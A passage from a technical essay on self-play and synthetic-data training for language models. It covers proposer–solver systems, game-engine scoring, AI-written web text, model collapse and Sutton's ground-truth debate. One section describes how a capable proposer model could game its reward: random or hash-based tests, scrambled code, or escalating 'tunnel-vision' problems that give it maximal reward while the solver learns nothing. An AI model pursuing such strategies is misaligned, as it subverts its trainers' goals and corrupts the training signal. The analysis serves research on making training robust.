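| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

At 5%, the difference between agreement and correctness on the training problems had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy had barely changed. At 40%, the model had lost the skill it was training on, but this collapse didn't show in its average on a broader set of tests, which was 0.329, slightly above the starting 0.313.

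Another run kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of invalid problems through. By step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, well below the 0.668 reached by the run that admitted 5% from the start. This suggests that results vary considerably between runs, so the exact threshold is uncertain. With a strict filter, however, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training pool late in training, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the old ones.

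### Could a clever proposer stop the solver from learning?

Filters that work against today's proposers may fail against more capable ones. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in an appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a sufficiently capable proposer could earn its maximum reward while the solver learns nothing.

Their own system trains one model to insert bugs into real software and repair them. The proposer changes the code, chooses tests that reveal the bug, and writes a script to run them. An automatic check confirms that the tests pass on the original code and that enough of them fail after the change. The solver earns +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. If s is the share of successful repairs, the proposer's reward for a valid bug is

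1 − 1.8s, or −0.8 if s is 0 or 1.

The system estimates s from eight attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the proposer's average reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸,

where the last term accounts for the chance that all eight attempts fail. This is highest, at about 0.37, when p is about 0.26. The proposer therefore does best when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time, and it has no stake in whether the solver improves.

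One way to reach that rate is to write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. The solver then averages 0.26 − 0.74 = −0.48 whatever it does, and training reinforces whichever repairs happened to be lucky. Wei and colleagues go through the obvious countermeasures:

- Suppose the tests must give the same result every time. The proposer can compute a number from the text of the solver's code and let that number determine the result. The same repair then always gets the same result, but which repairs pass is still arbitrary.
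- Suppose the original code must pass. The test can recognise the original code and make an exception for it.
- Suppose the proposer may not change the tests at all. It can put the random failure into the program and scramble the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver cannot find the change.

They call such strategies dominant, meaning the proposer gets its best result whatever the solver does. According to a footnote, the last one is not strictly dominant, because the solver could make the code even worse, though it has no incentive to.

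A similar trick would pass the checks in Absolute Zero. A program could apply a long series of multiplications to its input and return the remainder after division by four. The output is the same on every run. If the solver can't carry out such a long calculation, it has to guess and is right about a quarter of the time, so the proposer's average reward is about 0.75.

The proposer can also hold back learning with valid problems. Suppose it poses only multiplication problems and makes the numbers longer whenever the solver improves. The solver gets better at multiplication up to a point, but practices nothing else. Chaining problems together has the same effect. A solver that gets 70% of single problems right completes a chain of four about 24% of the time, and when it reaches 90% on single problems, a chain of 13 lowers its success rate to about 25% again. Wei and colleagues call such a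 proposer a tunnel-vision challenger, and point out that it doesn't need any control over the tests.

In chess, neither player can do any of this. A player can make the game harder for the opponent only by making better legal moves, and checkmate counts the same whoever delivers it. Each loss to a stronger opponent contains evidence about the loser's mistakes. With enough computation and a large enough network, more self-play should therefore bring both sides closer to perfect play, which is the purpose of the training. A proposer, however, can set the rules of the solver's task, as if one player in the stone game could add a rule that a coin toss decides the winner. The proposer's best strategy is then worthless to the people training the model, and training that brings the proposer closer to that strategy makes the results worse.

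This argument concerns what an ideal proposer could do. Wei and colleagues did not observe this behavior, and they note that even a very intelligent proposer might not find these strategies if it were unaware of its situation. In their experiments, a proposer with simple instructions had the opposite problem and wrote trivial one-line bugs. Rewarding the proposer only for passing the validity checks, with no information about the solver's success, worked almost as well as the full reward. The unfiltered runs in Survive or Collapse come closer to showing the behavior, since their proposers filled the training pool with programs whose outputs varied, but there is no evidence that the proposers had learned this as a strategy.

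The proposed remedies restrict self-play. Wei and colleagues recommend basing problems on a large and varied body of real material, such as existing software, and keeping the proposer close to its initial instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human language, since two copies of a model could drift into a private language. Real material also provides knowledge that a model could not get by experimenting alone. A person who could only experiment with Python might learn all its intricacies, but would never learn what real software contains. Trained on real software, their 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, and did better than the same model trained with human-written problem descriptions.

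*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) also modifies R-Zero. Its proposer receives a few human-written examples when it writes a problem, and its solver trains on medium-difficulty problems, both human-written and generated.

### Text games scored by an engine

Another way to keep the proposer from changing the rules is to have the model play games it did not write. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three hand-written text games: noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a trading game. One model played both sides, and a game engine assigned +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game, as in AlphaZero's training.

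Moving first is often an advantage, so the same result can mean different things for the two players. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract from each result the average for that game and seat before each update. If the first player in a game averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth +1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

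Self-play on games raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7. The games are not scored on mathematics, so the tests measure a side effect of the objective. Liu and colleagues suggest that habits such as working through cases and computing expected values carry over from the games.

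Three games offer little variety, and writing more by hand is slow. Li and colleagues, whose GameSmith trains one seat at a time against a frozen copy, had language models write new games. All games of a given type share fixed code that scores a win as +1 and a loss as −1, shows each player the board and keeps hidden information hidden. One model writes a description of a new game, and a second fills in the functions that determine which moves are legal, what each move does and who has won. The second model cannot change the fixed code.

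A game could still run without errors and have the wrong rules, so Li and colleagues put each one through several tests. Most of these play two versions of a game from the same random starting point with the same sequence of choices:

- If the versions differ only in how the text describes the board, the outcomes must be identical.
- If a rule has changed, at least one outcome must change.
- Every game must end, and the two players' rewards must add up to zero.
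- Changing a hidden card must not change what the other player sees.

A model from a different family then writes the game again from the same description, without seeing the first version. If the two versions ever differ on an outcome, the game is rejected. This is a stronger check than running one program twice, which would never reveal a rule that the program consistently gets wrong. The two models could still misread the description in the same way.

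The process produced 26 new games. The collection has 336 versions, counting the original three games and all variations in rules, size and presentation. The learner first imitated games that a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, had played against itself, and then played against a copy of itself. The results are averages over 13 reasoning tests for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Training | Average score |
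|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation, three original games | 60.6 |
| Imitation, problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitation, GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| Imitation, then self-play, three original games | 62.5 |
| Imitation, then self-play, GameSmith's games | 64.9 |

Of the 19.4-point gain, 17.0 points came from imitating the larger model and 2.4 from self-play. The new games added about two points over the original three games at each stage. On three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points after imitation. The gain from self-play also depended on an improved way of estimating the average result for each game and seat. With SPIRAL's method on the same games, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 62.7. These results support using a wider range of games, but provide less evidence about how much a model can learn from self-play alone.

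### What the learner can change

AlphaZero influences which positions it trains on and which moves it plays, but not how a finished game is scored. The language-model systems differ in which of these the model influences.

| System | Who writes the problems or games | What scores the answers | How the learner can affect the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The learner | Python's output | Through the programs it writes |
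| R-Zero | A trained copy of the same starting model | The solver's most common answer | By changing its own answers |
| Language Self-Play | The learner | A reward model and a frozen copy | By finding replies they overrate |
| Self-Play SWE-RL | The learner, using real software | Tests that the learner selects | Through the tests and the script that runs them |
| SPIRAL | People | A game engine | Not at all |
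| GameSmith | Other language models | A game engine with fixed scoring code | Not at all |

In every row the learner produces the answers, so the rows differ in D and R. In SPIRAL and GameSmith, the learner controls neither, and only the opponent changes as the model learns. In Absolute Zero, the learner determines D. Python's output for a given program stays the same, but the average score depends on which programs the learner writes. A rise in that average could mean the solver has improved or the problems have become easier, so researchers need outside tests to tell the two apart.

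In R-Zero, both D and R change. The label for the same question can change from 12 to 21 because more of the solver's attempts now give 21. Mathematics still determines the true answer, but the reward does not depend on it. Language Self-Play has a fixed R, but it measures how highly two models rate a reply, and the learner can raise that score without giving better answers. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge also evolves during training, alongside the proposer and the solver.

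## Language models trained on web text that models help to write

Before a language model sets itself problems, it learns in pretraining to predict the next word of text collected largely from the web. Pretraining involves no game or opponent. But people now publish a good deal of text that language models wrote, and later models train on some of it, much as later versions of a self-play program train on the moves of earlier ones.

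### The next-word loss

After each word of a text, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. Averaged over text with distribution D, this is

L(θ, D) = −E_D[log p_θ(next word | text so far)].

AlphaZero's move probabilities train on the same kind of loss, with the search's visit shares in place of the actual next word.

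The loss is the sum of two parts:

L(θ, D) = H(D) + KL(D, p_θ).

The entropy H(D) measures how unpredictable the text is, even to someone who knows every frequency in it. The second part, which is the only part training can reduce, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those frequencies. It is zero when they match.

Suppose "The cat sat on the" continues with "mat" in 50% of texts, "sofa" in 25% and "floor" in 25%. The entropy of the next word is 1.5 bits. A model that gives "mat" 25%, "sofa" 50% and "floor" 25% has a loss of 1.75 bits, of which 1.5 come from the entropy of the text and 0.25 from the model's error. The best model gives the three words exactly 50%, 25% and 25%.

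Suppose writers change their habits, and the frequencies become 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The loss formula is the same, but different predictions now minimize it, and the model that used to be perfect has a loss 0.19 bits above the lowest possible. Yet its loss has fallen from 1.5 to 1.25 bits, because the new text is easier to predict. A falling loss on new text therefore doesn't show that a model has improved, just as losses from different days of AlphaGo Zero's training were not directly comparable.

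During one training run on a fixed collection of text, D and the objective stay the same. The minimum moves between runs, when developers collect new text.

### How much of the web do models write?

A corpus can change for reasons unrelated to language models, such as when a new champion wins a title, a product gets a new name, or a slang word goes out of fashion. These changes move the minimum whether or not anyone has deployed a model, so they resemble a change in the rules more than a change of opponent. The changes that earlier models cause are more like self-play, and the first question is how large they are.

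*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 24% of the web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, dating back to 2019, in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share of pages with such text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

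Nobody knows for certain who wrote most of these pages, so the estimate depends on imperfect detectors. Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written pages and 5% of human ones. If it flags 25% of all pages, the true share x satisfies

0.9x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.25,

which gives about 23.5%. Visokay and colleagues make a more elaborate correction of this kind. They estimate the detectors' error rates from texts of known origin and from pages archived before 2022, when very few pages can have been machine-written. Some error probably remains, since their corrected figures for 2019 still range from 0.8% to 4.9% in different parts of the web.

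The share of machine-written pages was 11.6% among the most heavily linked sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% among the least linked, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A developer who prefers well-known sites would therefore collect less machine-written text than the average suggests. The 24% also counts pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, so it does not measure the share of words that models produced.

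Some other published figures are much higher. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites an industry study that found AI-generated material in 74.2% of newly published pages. That can be consistent with 24% of all pages, because the web still contains many old ones. The paper also cites a figure of 30–40% of the active web being synthetic by 2025, which is harder to reconcile with the 24%.

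Satharasi and Iyengar also measured how similar English Wikipedia articles were to one another in each year from 2013 to 2025. Similarity rose steadily, which they treat as an early sign of models' influence. But the rise began years before the public had chatbots. They suggest that older neural networks used for translation may have caused it, and changes in how people edit Wikipedia could have done so too. We can't tell from growing similarity alone how much of it is due to models.

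### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of data that depend on the model in use. A bank that predicts a default may charge the borrower more interest, for example, which makes default more likely. They write the data's distribution as D(θ), where θ is the deployed model. If the developer retrains on whatever data the last model produced, each new model is

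θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises L(θ, D(θ_t)).

Suppose the model predicts a single number, and its prediction affects the next data set, whose mean is 1 + 0.5 × that prediction. With squared error, the best prediction for a fixed data set is its mean. If the first prediction is 0, repeated retraining gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. At 2, the mean is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

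Retraining converges here because the mean of the data moves only half as much as the prediction. If the mean were 1 + 1.5 × the last prediction, the predictions would run 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. A stable point would still exist, at −2, but retraining would move away from it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges for losses with a single well-curved minimum when the data shift little enough in response to the predictions. A large neural network's loss is not of this kind, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining language models will converge.

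A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the data that it causes. In the example above, 2 is both stable and optimal. But suppose that larger predictions also make the data more scattered, with a variance of one quarter of the squared prediction.

| Prediction | Mean of the data it causes | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
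| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The optimal prediction is 1 because it keeps the data predictable, even though it is wrong by 0.5 on average. Retraining from a prediction of 0 reaches 1 at the first step, but then moves away from it because the mean of the data has shifted to 1.5.

A language model could in principle reduce its loss by making everyone's writing more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this, and few people would want it to. It treats the corpus as fixed, much as a temporal-difference update treats its target as fixed.

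### How this differs from self-play

Retraining on web text and self-play both use a fixed function of two arguments, and in both the second argument moves.

| | Self-play | Retraining on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | J(v, w), the average result of policy v against policy w | L(θ, D), the loss of model θ on text D |
| What moves | The opponent w | The corpus D |
| How a new version affects it | The new version becomes an opponent | People publish some of its text |
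| Learner's share of the data | All of it, in pure self-play | The part that earlier models wrote |
| What determines the right answer | The rules score the finished game | The next word in the text |
| Result against an exact copy | 0 | H(D), the lowest possible loss |

The main difference is what determines the right answer. When a program plays a copy of itself, the copy chooses half the moves, but the rules of the game decide who won. When a language model trains on text that an earlier model wrote, that text supplies both the context and the correct next word. If the earlier model wrote that a treaty dates from 1921, training counts "1921" as the correct next word, whatever the true date.

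In the stone game, a learner could score above zero against a frozen copy of itself by improving its play, so training rewarded better play. But a model that trains on its own text starts with KL = 0, the minimum, so any change to its predictions raises its average loss. With unlimited text, training would leave the model unchanged.

When a model trains on a limited amount of its own text, its word frequencies change at random. Suppose it writes "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" the rest, and trains on ten of its own words by copying their frequencies. If eight of the ten happen to be "heads", the next model writes "heads" 80% of the time, and nothing pulls it back towards 60%. After enough rounds, one of the two words disappears for good. Nobody can predict which one, though "heads" survives in 60% of cases.

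Fresh human text removes much of this problem. Suppose people write "mat" 50% of the time, the first model writes it 70% of the time, and each later corpus is three quarters human text and one quarter text from the latest model. If each later model matches its corpus exactly, the second writes "mat" 55% of the time, the third 51.25%, and later ones approach 50%. If models wrote the whole corpus, the figure would stay at 70%, or wherever it started. Estimates that only have to agree with one another, as in the two-position chain, can also stay wrong indefinitely.

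This calculation assumes that people's writing habits stay the same. If people pick up phrases from the model output they read, the human-written part of the corpus changes too. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on this feedback. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse from one generation to the next. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare events disappeared first, and later the output lost most of its variety. When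 each generation kept 10% of the original data, the decline was much smaller.

The mathematics is clearest with a bell curve. Suppose we draw ten numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution using their mean and their average squared distance from it, then draw ten numbers from the new distribution and repeat. Each fit multiplies the variance by 0.9 on average, because ten numbers lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one. The expected variance is 35% of the original after ten generations and about 0.5% after 50. The mean also drifts, and after 50 generations it is typically about one original standard deviation from where it began. With 1,000 numbers per generation, 95% of the variance would remain after 50 generations.

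Correcting the formula for this bias doesn't prevent the collapse. In almost every run, the variance still shrinks towards zero. The average variance over many runs stays constant after the correction, but only because the variance grows very large in a few of them.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that such experiments throw away the old data, which developers have no reason to do. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to the old. For linear regression, replacement makes the extra error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times that of the first. With accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first. Roughly speaking, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data, so its errors have little influence, and the contributions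 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … add up to a finite number. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

A bounded error may still do harm. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a corpus in which a fixed share of the data is synthetic and comes from a slightly different distribution. Even if that share is small, adding more data of the same mixture eventually stops helping, because the model learns the mixture's distribution. In the cat example, a model trained on a corpus with "mat" at 55% learns 55%, however large the corpus is.

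Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from different uses of the term. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues count eight definitions, from a complete loss of variety to any slowdown in improvement. They argue that the most alarming forecasts depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all real data. The web in 2026 is closer to the case where machine-written text is added to human text rather than replacing it. Old pages survive in archives, people still write new ones, and most machine-written text has gone through some human selection before publication.

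### Selection by a verifier

Selecting which model outputs to train on can prevent the decline, not just slow it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute properties of matrices and to summarise news. Training on unselected model output worsened performance on both tasks, but keeping only the outputs that a verifier selected prevented this, even when the verifier was imperfect. Pu and colleagues (2026) also found that a Python filter kept self-training stable.

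The verifier's mistakes matter more over time. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, one common wrong answer 10%, and other wrong answers 30%. The verifier accepts 90% of the right answers, always accepts the common mistake, and rejects everything else. Each new model copies the accepted answers.

| Rounds of retraining | Right answers | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% |
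| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% |
| 20 | 42% | 58% |

The first round brings a large improvement, and someone who stopped there would conclude that the method works. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern in theory. Verified retraining can help in the short run, but in the long run it brings the model to whatever the verifier favours, so the verifier replaces the original text as the ground truth.

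If the verifier is the score of a game, the designers want this long-run result. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that learns to predict players' actions and then acts by predicting what a successful player would do next. In the paper's three-card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses.

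If the training data come from random players, only a third of the winners started with diamonds, because most players who did so later made a mistake and lost. The model therefore starts with diamonds only a third of the time, although it would finish the sequence correctly if it did. Its prediction is accurate for the random players but not for its own play. If the model is repeatedly retrained on only the games it wins, the share of games that start with diamonds rises to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and approaches 1.

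Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure always converges to an optimal policy in a finite game of this kind if the first model gives every action some chance. They contrast it with self-play because it needs no second player. The environment follows fixed probabilities, so the best policy stays the same while the model retrains. The theorem would no longer apply if the model played against a copy of itself that also retrained.

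In another test, a model played noughts and crosses against a random opponent. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games.

In a second experiment, a model treats its own guesses as evidence. Experts open a padlock with 15 switches. They know the whole code, including five settings that change from game to game and are never shown to the model. The model learns that whenever an expert flips one of these five switches, the new setting is right. When the model flips one itself, it draws the same conclusion, although it was only guessing. Retraining the model on its own attempts, with a record of whether the lock opened, reduced the measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18.

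Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models can make the same mistake. A model with no information about who wrote a paper outputs "Maxwell" as a guess, then takes its own sentence as input and continues as if Maxwell were the author. If someone publishes the answer, a later model may also use it as evidence. The first kind of mistake was corrected when the padlock stayed shut, but a web page provides no such correction.

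### Sutton's claim that there is no ground truth

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, made a broader objection in *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025. He said that language models have no ground truth because nothing defines the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward. A model of the world can also be checked, by comparing its predictions with what happens. He argued that a language model learns only what a person would say.

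Patel replied that next-word prediction does exactly this, since the model makes a prediction and updates when the result is surprising. Sutton answered that the next word is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. Once people are using the model, it may output a prediction of a user's reply, but it does not change if the user replies differently.

Each of the three candidates for ground truth in a game has a counterpart in text. Suppose 70% of texts that name a capital of Australia name Canberra and 30% name Sydney.

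| In a game | In text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of one game | The word that follows in one document | "Sydney", in a mistaken blog post |
| Value under current play | How often each word follows in the corpus | 70% Canberra, 30% Sydney |
| Exact value | The true answer, if there is one | Canberra |

Sutton's claim is wrong by the first two standards. A new document can show that a prediction was bad, and the frequencies in the corpus are facts regardless of what a model predicts. Patel is right that next-word prediction can be checked against something.

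But neither standard defines the right thing to say, and this is the stronger part of Sutton's case. A perfect predictor of this corpus would answer "Sydney" 30% of the time, since predicting text better doesn't make the text truer. In a game, the same rules produce both the single outcome and the exact value, and the value under current play approaches the exact value as both players approach perfect play. Many requests to a language model, such as one for a poem, have no exact answer.

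The gap between frequency and truth is often smaller than in this example. A model can reduce its loss by learning that encyclopedias give Australia's capital as Canberra while careless posts sometimes give it as Sydney, so prediction rewards knowing which sources are reliable. Patel argues in a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, that the pressure to predict has given models a detailed representation of the world. But this knowledge alone doesn't make a model answer as an encyclopedia would.

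Sutton's point about surprise concerns whether a system keeps learning after training, which is a separate question from whether its answers have a standard of correctness. AlphaZero's network also stays the same during a match against Stockfish, however surprising Stockfish's moves are, but the rules still determine who won.

Patel also proposed that next-word prediction is the model's goal. Sutton rejected this because predicting words doesn't influence which words arrive. He is right about a single training run, but a model does influence the words that later models train on, as the 24% of web pages shows. The loss doesn't reward this influence, so it doesn't give the model a goal in Sutton's sense.

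In the later essay, Patel describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one word long, in which the model receives a reward for predicting well. The comparison works only if the reward depends on all the probabilities the model gives. If the model had to choose one word and received 1 for a match, always choosing "mat" would average 0.5 in the first corpus above, while choosing words at their true frequencies would average 0.375. Under the next-word loss, predicting the true frequencies does better than always predicting "mat", because a model that gives "sofa" zero probability has an infinite loss whenever "sofa" appears.

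### Can imitation be a starting point?

Patel's best argument is that imitating human text helps a model learn from ground truth later, even if next-word prediction has none of its own. He grants that imitation teaches a model what a person was likely to say. But models first trained on human text have since won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written working applications, after further training that checked whether their proofs and programs worked. He argues that nobody could have trained them to do this from scratch, because they would almost never have produced a correct answer to reward.

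Sutton objected in the interview that prior knowledge must be knowledge of something, so the word "prior" makes no sense without a truth for it to approximate. But a starting policy can be useful without being a belief about the reward. It only has to succeed often enough for training to have successes to reinforce. In Douglas and colleagues' padlock task, a small-scale example, the model that first imitated experts and then trained on its own attempts opened the lock 17% of the time, compared with 0.05% for a model trained without expert examples. Imitation had taught the first model the ten switch settings that never change.

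Sutton accepts that a system can have a goal in mathematics, which is to find the proof. He considers this a special case because mathematics involves computing consequences, whereas a system has to learn from experience how the physical world responds. He also grants that people could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later. But he objects that, historically, researchers who started with human knowledge became attached to it, and methods that depended less on it overtook them.

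The history of Go supports both of them. AlphaZero, which trained without human games, became stronger than AlphaGo, which started with them. But Patel points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman, so the human games had not prevented it from reaching that level. He expects a method that starts from nothing will probably win in the end, and compares human text to fossil fuel, which is limited but may have been a necessary step. The case for a human starting point is stronger for proving hard theorems than for Go, because random play still produces a winner in every game of Go, while random text almost never contains a valid proof of a hard theorem.

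### Rewards from the world

Sutton had set out his alternative earlier in 2025 with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data good enough to improve the best models is running out, and that any fixed method of generating synthetic data will soon fall behind the models it trains. They want systems to learn mainly from data that their own actions produce. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof checker.

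They divide rewards into two kinds. A reward based on human prejudgement comes from an expert who judges whether an action seems good, while a grounded reward comes from the action's results. If an assistant suggests a cake recipe, an expert's opinion of the recipe is prejudgement, but a report from someone who has eaten the cake is a grounded reward. People can therefore supply grounded rewards if they judge the result. Under prejudgement, a system can't discover a method that works better than the expert thinks it will.

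They also argue that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem with spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Each could have predicted its own corpus perfectly. They write that without contact with the world, such a system becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

The reward in their proposal would change over time, though. To help a user get fit, a neural network would combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a single number, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. The system would optimise this reward, while the designers would aim at the user's satisfaction. DeepNash also trained on a changing reward to reach a fixed solution. But the rules of Stratego determine that solution exactly, whereas a user may be satisfied with advice that doesn't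 work, or may want something different next year. An outcome can also be a poor measure of the purpose. For example, a tutor rewarded for exam results can raise them by teaching only what is in the exam.

Sutton has since left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found a laboratory for this kind of learning (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he repeated that language models have no goal or reward and cannot check facts for themselves (金, 2026, *强化学习之父*). Two days later he told reporters that the past eight years had disappointed him (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). He said that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown that programs can learn from simulated experience, and that the field had then turned to human data.

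He was harsher about synthetic data in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, calling it "a big mistake". He argued that a program that generates data describes a small, artificial world, while the real one is far more complicated. He has praised AlphaZero, whose training games all came from a simulator, but he says games and mathematics are different because people already know exactly how each move changes the situation. A chess simulator reproduces chess exactly, whereas a simulator of a robot's motors leaves out friction and wear that will affect the robot.

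Khurram Javed, his co-founder, asked who decides which synthetic data are good. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, suggested that developers could use the loss to decide, since they can see which data improve it. Javed replied that people still have to design the data, and that without the engineers nobody would know what to generate. Huang did not say which text the loss would be measured on. If earlier models wrote that text, a lower loss may only mean that the new model predicts their output better.

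Huang's other example was self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulators. Javed accepted that this can work, but pointed out that engineers had to repeatedly compare the simulator with real roads and correct it. He would rather have the system learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. MuZero already learns its model this way.

Sutton also said in the podcast that people keep a language model's knowledge correct by checking it during the training that follows pretraining, and then freeze the model. This is a more moderate claim than the one he made to Patel, because it implies that the answers have a standard of correctness and that people apply it. He still objects that the model can't apply the standard itself. Once it is frozen, the model will keep naming the old champion until someone collects new text or corrections and retrains it.
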